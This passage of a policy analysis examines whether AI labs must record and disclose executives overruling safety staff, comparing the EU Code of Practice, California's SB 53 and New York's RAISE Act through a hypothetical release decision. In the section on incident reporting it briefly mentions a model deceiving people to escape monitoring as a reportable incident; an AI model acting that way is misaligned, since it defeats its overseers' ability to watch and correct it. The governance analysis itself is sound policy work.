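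Secrecy is a smaller obstacle for override audits than for assessments of a model's abilities. To estimate how fast Anthropic's research was going, METR needed the company's most sensitive data, and it couldn't publish most of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The main findings of an override audit are mostly counts and dates. Moreno's lab could publish that its auditor found 46 overrides, six of them unrecorded, and three releases without a safety report. It could add that the auditor examined 29 cases and found two decisions unreasonable on the evidence available. These findings wouldn't help a competitor build a model or a terrorist misuse one.

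## What the law requires companies to keep and disclose

Moreno's lab could publish its auditor's count of 46 overrides, keep the count private, or never hire an auditor. Three sets of rules limit that choice: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and, from 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act. All three require developers of the most capable models to write about severe risks. None expressly requires a company to record that an executive rejected its safety staff's advice, so whether an override is recorded depends on how the company interprets more general duties.

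### Europe's Code of Practice

According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce their risks to society, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while the rest must prove compliance another way.

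The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows a company to go ahead with a model only if the company itself judges the risks acceptable, using criteria it wrote and a safety margin for uncertainty. The Code has no rule about whose judgment prevails if the safety staff think a risk is unacceptable and the chief executive disagrees.

The company must also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify accepting the risks, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to proceed. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a public summary, commits the company to including the justification and the conditions but doesn't mention a description of how the company decided to proceed.

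That description is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring disclosure of an override. It has to cover whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision, but the Code doesn't mention advice from the company's own staff. A company could write that its chief executive decided "after reviewing the safety committee's assessment", which would be true whether she followed or overruled the committee. The AI Office could fairly object that this omits the most important fact, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. Adding internal safety staff to the clause about outside evaluators would make the requirement explicit. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting suggested reviewing the text about every two years, so mid-2027 would be a natural time to make the change.

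The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on sale, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The office may give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days, but the company must still send its justification and its description of the decision without delay. The full report includes all the relevant test results, so an official who saw a poor result followed by a quick release might suspect an override and ask about it.

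#### What the company has to keep

Companies must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management so they can show them to the AI Office on request. Overruling safety staff is surely a key decision. But a company doesn't have to store this information in one place and may compile it after the AI Office asks. A folder of old emails might be enough, even if none explained why an executive rejected the safety staff's advice.

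The Code requires a company to keep technical documents describing the model, the tests and the safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on sale. It also requires the company to track key decisions, but sets no period for this.

The drafters explain that companies need to keep records before a serious incident because the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time anyone knows it matters. An executive's reasons for an override may be lost in the same way.

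#### Who has to be responsible

The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for risk at every level. A company is presumed to have complied if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk and a senior executive monitors it without also running research or product development. That executive would be well placed to tell the board about an override, though the Code doesn't require the executive to do so. A company with one executive in charge of both research and safety would have to give the monitoring job to someone else to qualify for the presumption.

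#### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models in August 2026 and gains it for models already on the market a year later, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

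The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A company therefore risks a fine if it hides an override after the AI Office asks for the records of that decision. But officials have to know enough about the decision to request its records.

### California's SB 53

California's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Because the model threshold is based on computing rather than danger, a company that found a more efficient way to train could build a very capable model below it without having to publish the law's transparency report for that model. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a covered model.

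*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires each of these companies to publish a framework describing how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and what internal governance ensures that this happens. Each company chooses the framework's content, so a lab could comply by promising that any executive who rejects safety advice will record the reasons, or by writing only that the chief executive decides.

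Under SB 53, a company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A promise in the framework to record overrides would therefore be legally enforceable, which gives companies a reason to leave it out. A lab could instead adopt the same rule as an internal policy, and breaking that policy would not by itself violate the law.

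By the time it releases a model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. None of these summaries has to include what safety staff recommended or who disagreed.

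#### When silence becomes misleading

Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Suppose a lab's chief executive released a model even though its safety committee wanted to wait. The lab would be making a false statement if it announced that the committee had endorsed the release. The statement "after review by our safety committee, we judged the safeguards sufficient" would be literally true, but most readers would assume that the committee agreed.

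A court would have to decide whether mentioning the committee without disclosing the disagreement was misleading enough to matter. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. To reduce its legal risk, a company could either disclose the disagreement or not mention the committee. Many would leave the committee out, so the ban on misleading statements may prevent false claims of agreement without revealing any overrides.

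#### Gaps in retention and incident reporting

A company that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years. The rule doesn't cover documents the company never had to publish. So a lab that deleted its committee's recommendation the day after a release wouldn't breach the rule, though it might breach a promise in its own framework.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every kind of reportable incident involves actual harm, except dangerous deception by a model trying to escape monitoring. Companies never have to report overruling their safety staff if the decision turns out well, although an employee who thinks the decision is dangerous may be able to report it through the law's protected channel.

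California's public records law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about incidents.

### What New York adds

New York originally passed a tougher law, which would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra. A safety committee's written objection could then have been the state's best evidence in court. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that removed the ban and replaced the original law with one close to California's.

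The amendment also shortened how long developers must keep some records. The earlier text, in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, required a developer to keep its unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The amended law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to keep redacted information for only five years. If a company sold a model for six years, it could discard the information it redacted at launch a year before sales ended.

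New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. It needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set another reasonable schedule itself. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, as published by Public.Law, raises fines to $3 million for repeat violations, including breaches of the company's own framework.

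Large developers will also have to register with the state, on a form that covers ownership, addresses and contacts but not safety decisions. The fees they pay will be more useful, because they will cover the running costs of the new office that supervises these developers. That office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as having led in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Its staff will be used to asking companies for internal records.

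### Could Washington displace the state laws?

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

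A House draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

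A duty of care could matter more for overrides than anything in the state laws. To defend itself, a company would have to show that it acted reasonably, so it would want a record of any good reasons it had for an override.

By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden either state law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Whatever Congress does, American companies that sell their most capable models in Europe will have to satisfy the AI Office.

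### One lawful override under three sets of rules

Suppose Moreno's directors let her decision stand and the lab releases its model to 3,000 business customers, some in Europe, California and New York. Nobody is harmed in the following year. The lab is large enough that all three sets of rules apply, and it has signed the European Code. Its published framework gives the chief executive the final decision and allows its filters to miss up to 5% of dangerous test requests. Moreno's two filters missed 2.5%, so the release complies with the framework even though the safety committee had recommended a delay.

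The AI Office would have the test results, Moreno's justification, and probably a sentence about the committee's review, worded to avoid revealing the outcome. If customers got the five dangerous answers a month that Moreno predicted, her justification would still hold, and the lab wouldn't need to revise the report because of them.

California and New York would receive nothing about the override. The lab released the model to customers, so the summaries of internal use wouldn't cover the decision, and five dangerous answers a month that hurt nobody don't count as a critical safety incident. Residents of both states could read the lab's published summary of its tests, but they would have no reason to suspect that the lab's committee had wanted to delay the release.

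| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the lab record the override? | Probably, as a "key decision", but not in any set form | No, unless its framework requires it | No, unless its framework requires it |
| How long must it keep the record? | No stated period; ten years for documents on tests and safeguards | No stated period | No stated period |
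| What does the regulator receive? | The justification, the test results and a description of the decision; more if it asks | Nothing beyond what the lab publishes | Nothing beyond what the lab publishes |
| What does the public see? | At most a summary of the risks and safeguards | Summaries of the assessments and their results | Summaries of the assessments and their results |

The table assumes that the lab tells the truth and does only what the law requires. Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors might find the override in the lab's files, but they would have little reason to mention it because the release complied with the framework.

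### Should companies have to disclose overrides?

The strongest reason to require disclosure is that people outside the lab bear the risk. Moreno accepted five dangerous answers a month on behalf of people who had never heard of her lab. Under the present rules, they could learn of the disagreement only if the lab volunteered it, someone leaked it or a disaster led to a lawsuit. Disclosure would also let regulators compare companies and would reveal overrides that did no harm, which news reports almost never cover. California's legislators accepted a similar argument for risk reporting in general, finding that voluntary reports were inconsistent and insufficient.

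Opponents of public disclosure can reply that people write less when they expect outsiders to read it. A committee that now writes "the filter misses 80 of 400 requests and we recommend a 30-day delay" might write only "we discussed the filter", and an executive might settle the matter by phone. Disclosure would then give the public little information and leave directors without a useful record.

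There isn't much evidence about how much disclosure would discourage safety staff from writing candidly. The American rule that would have made chemical plants report declined safety recommendations hasn't taken effect. British officials and ministers still write candid letters about disputed spending, and the FDA's reviewers explained their objections to Elevidys in detail. But an AI company can dismiss a researcher more easily than a government can dismiss a civil servant, so safety staff at a lab may well be more careful about what they write.

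Opponents can also cite security and trade secrets. California exempted incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public records law partly because disclosure could threaten public safety. These concerns are good reasons for removing technical details, but not for hiding that an override took place.

### Confidential filing, delayed publication and counts

A law could require disclosure without making every record public immediately. Under **confidential filing**, the company would send each override record to a regulator within a few days. The record could include technical details, so the regulator could judge the decision as well as learn of it. Both states already have confidential channels for internal-use summaries, and companies could file these records through them.

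The weakness is that the public has to trust the regulator to read what it receives. In 2025 the European Code's chairs backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and complained that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. If ten companies each filed 40 records a year, officials could read all 400 but investigate only a few. New York's fees on developers are one way to pay for more staff.

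**Delayed publication** would let outsiders judge the decisions too. By the time Moreno's record became public a year later, her engineers should have replaced the weak filter, and most of what a competitor could learn would be out of date. A fixed delay works badly for models with published weights, because people may still be running the old version. The European Code's rules on outside evaluators offer a sensible model for such cases. A company can normally delay publishing the evaluators' findings for no more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. A law on overrides could similarly set a one-year limit and make the company ask the regulator for any extension. Delay wouldn't do much to reassure staff who fear seeing their names in print, so the published version should name only the person who made the decision.

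**Published counts** reveal the least and would be the easiest for companies to accept. They give nobody a reason to write less candidly. The total number of recommendations must be published too. Moreno's lab had 46 overrides out of 400 recommendations, or about 12%, while a lab with 10 out of 40 would have fewer overrides but a higher rate, 25%. The counts must also identify the company. If a state combined companies' figures, as California will do for incidents, and reported 60 overrides across five companies, readers couldn't tell whether each had 12 or one had 52 and the others had two each.

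A company could still improve its figures by pressuring staff to withdraw their recommendations, or by encouraging many trivial ones that executives could easily accept. The count should therefore cover only severe risks and include recommendations that staff withdrew or softened after talking to management, and an auditor would have to check it.

Confidential filing and published counts work well together because the regulator can check the counts against the records. Delayed publication would add most for the few overrides that involve the gravest risks, where the public has the strongest claim to know the reasons and a regulator's silence would be hardest to accept.

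New York may be able to require some of this without a new law. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, its office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency. DWT notes that California's agency has no comparably broad power to make rules. A developer might argue in court that New York's legislators never meant to include internal disagreements. The office could reduce that risk by starting with confidential filings for overrides that involve the catastrophic risks the law already defines.
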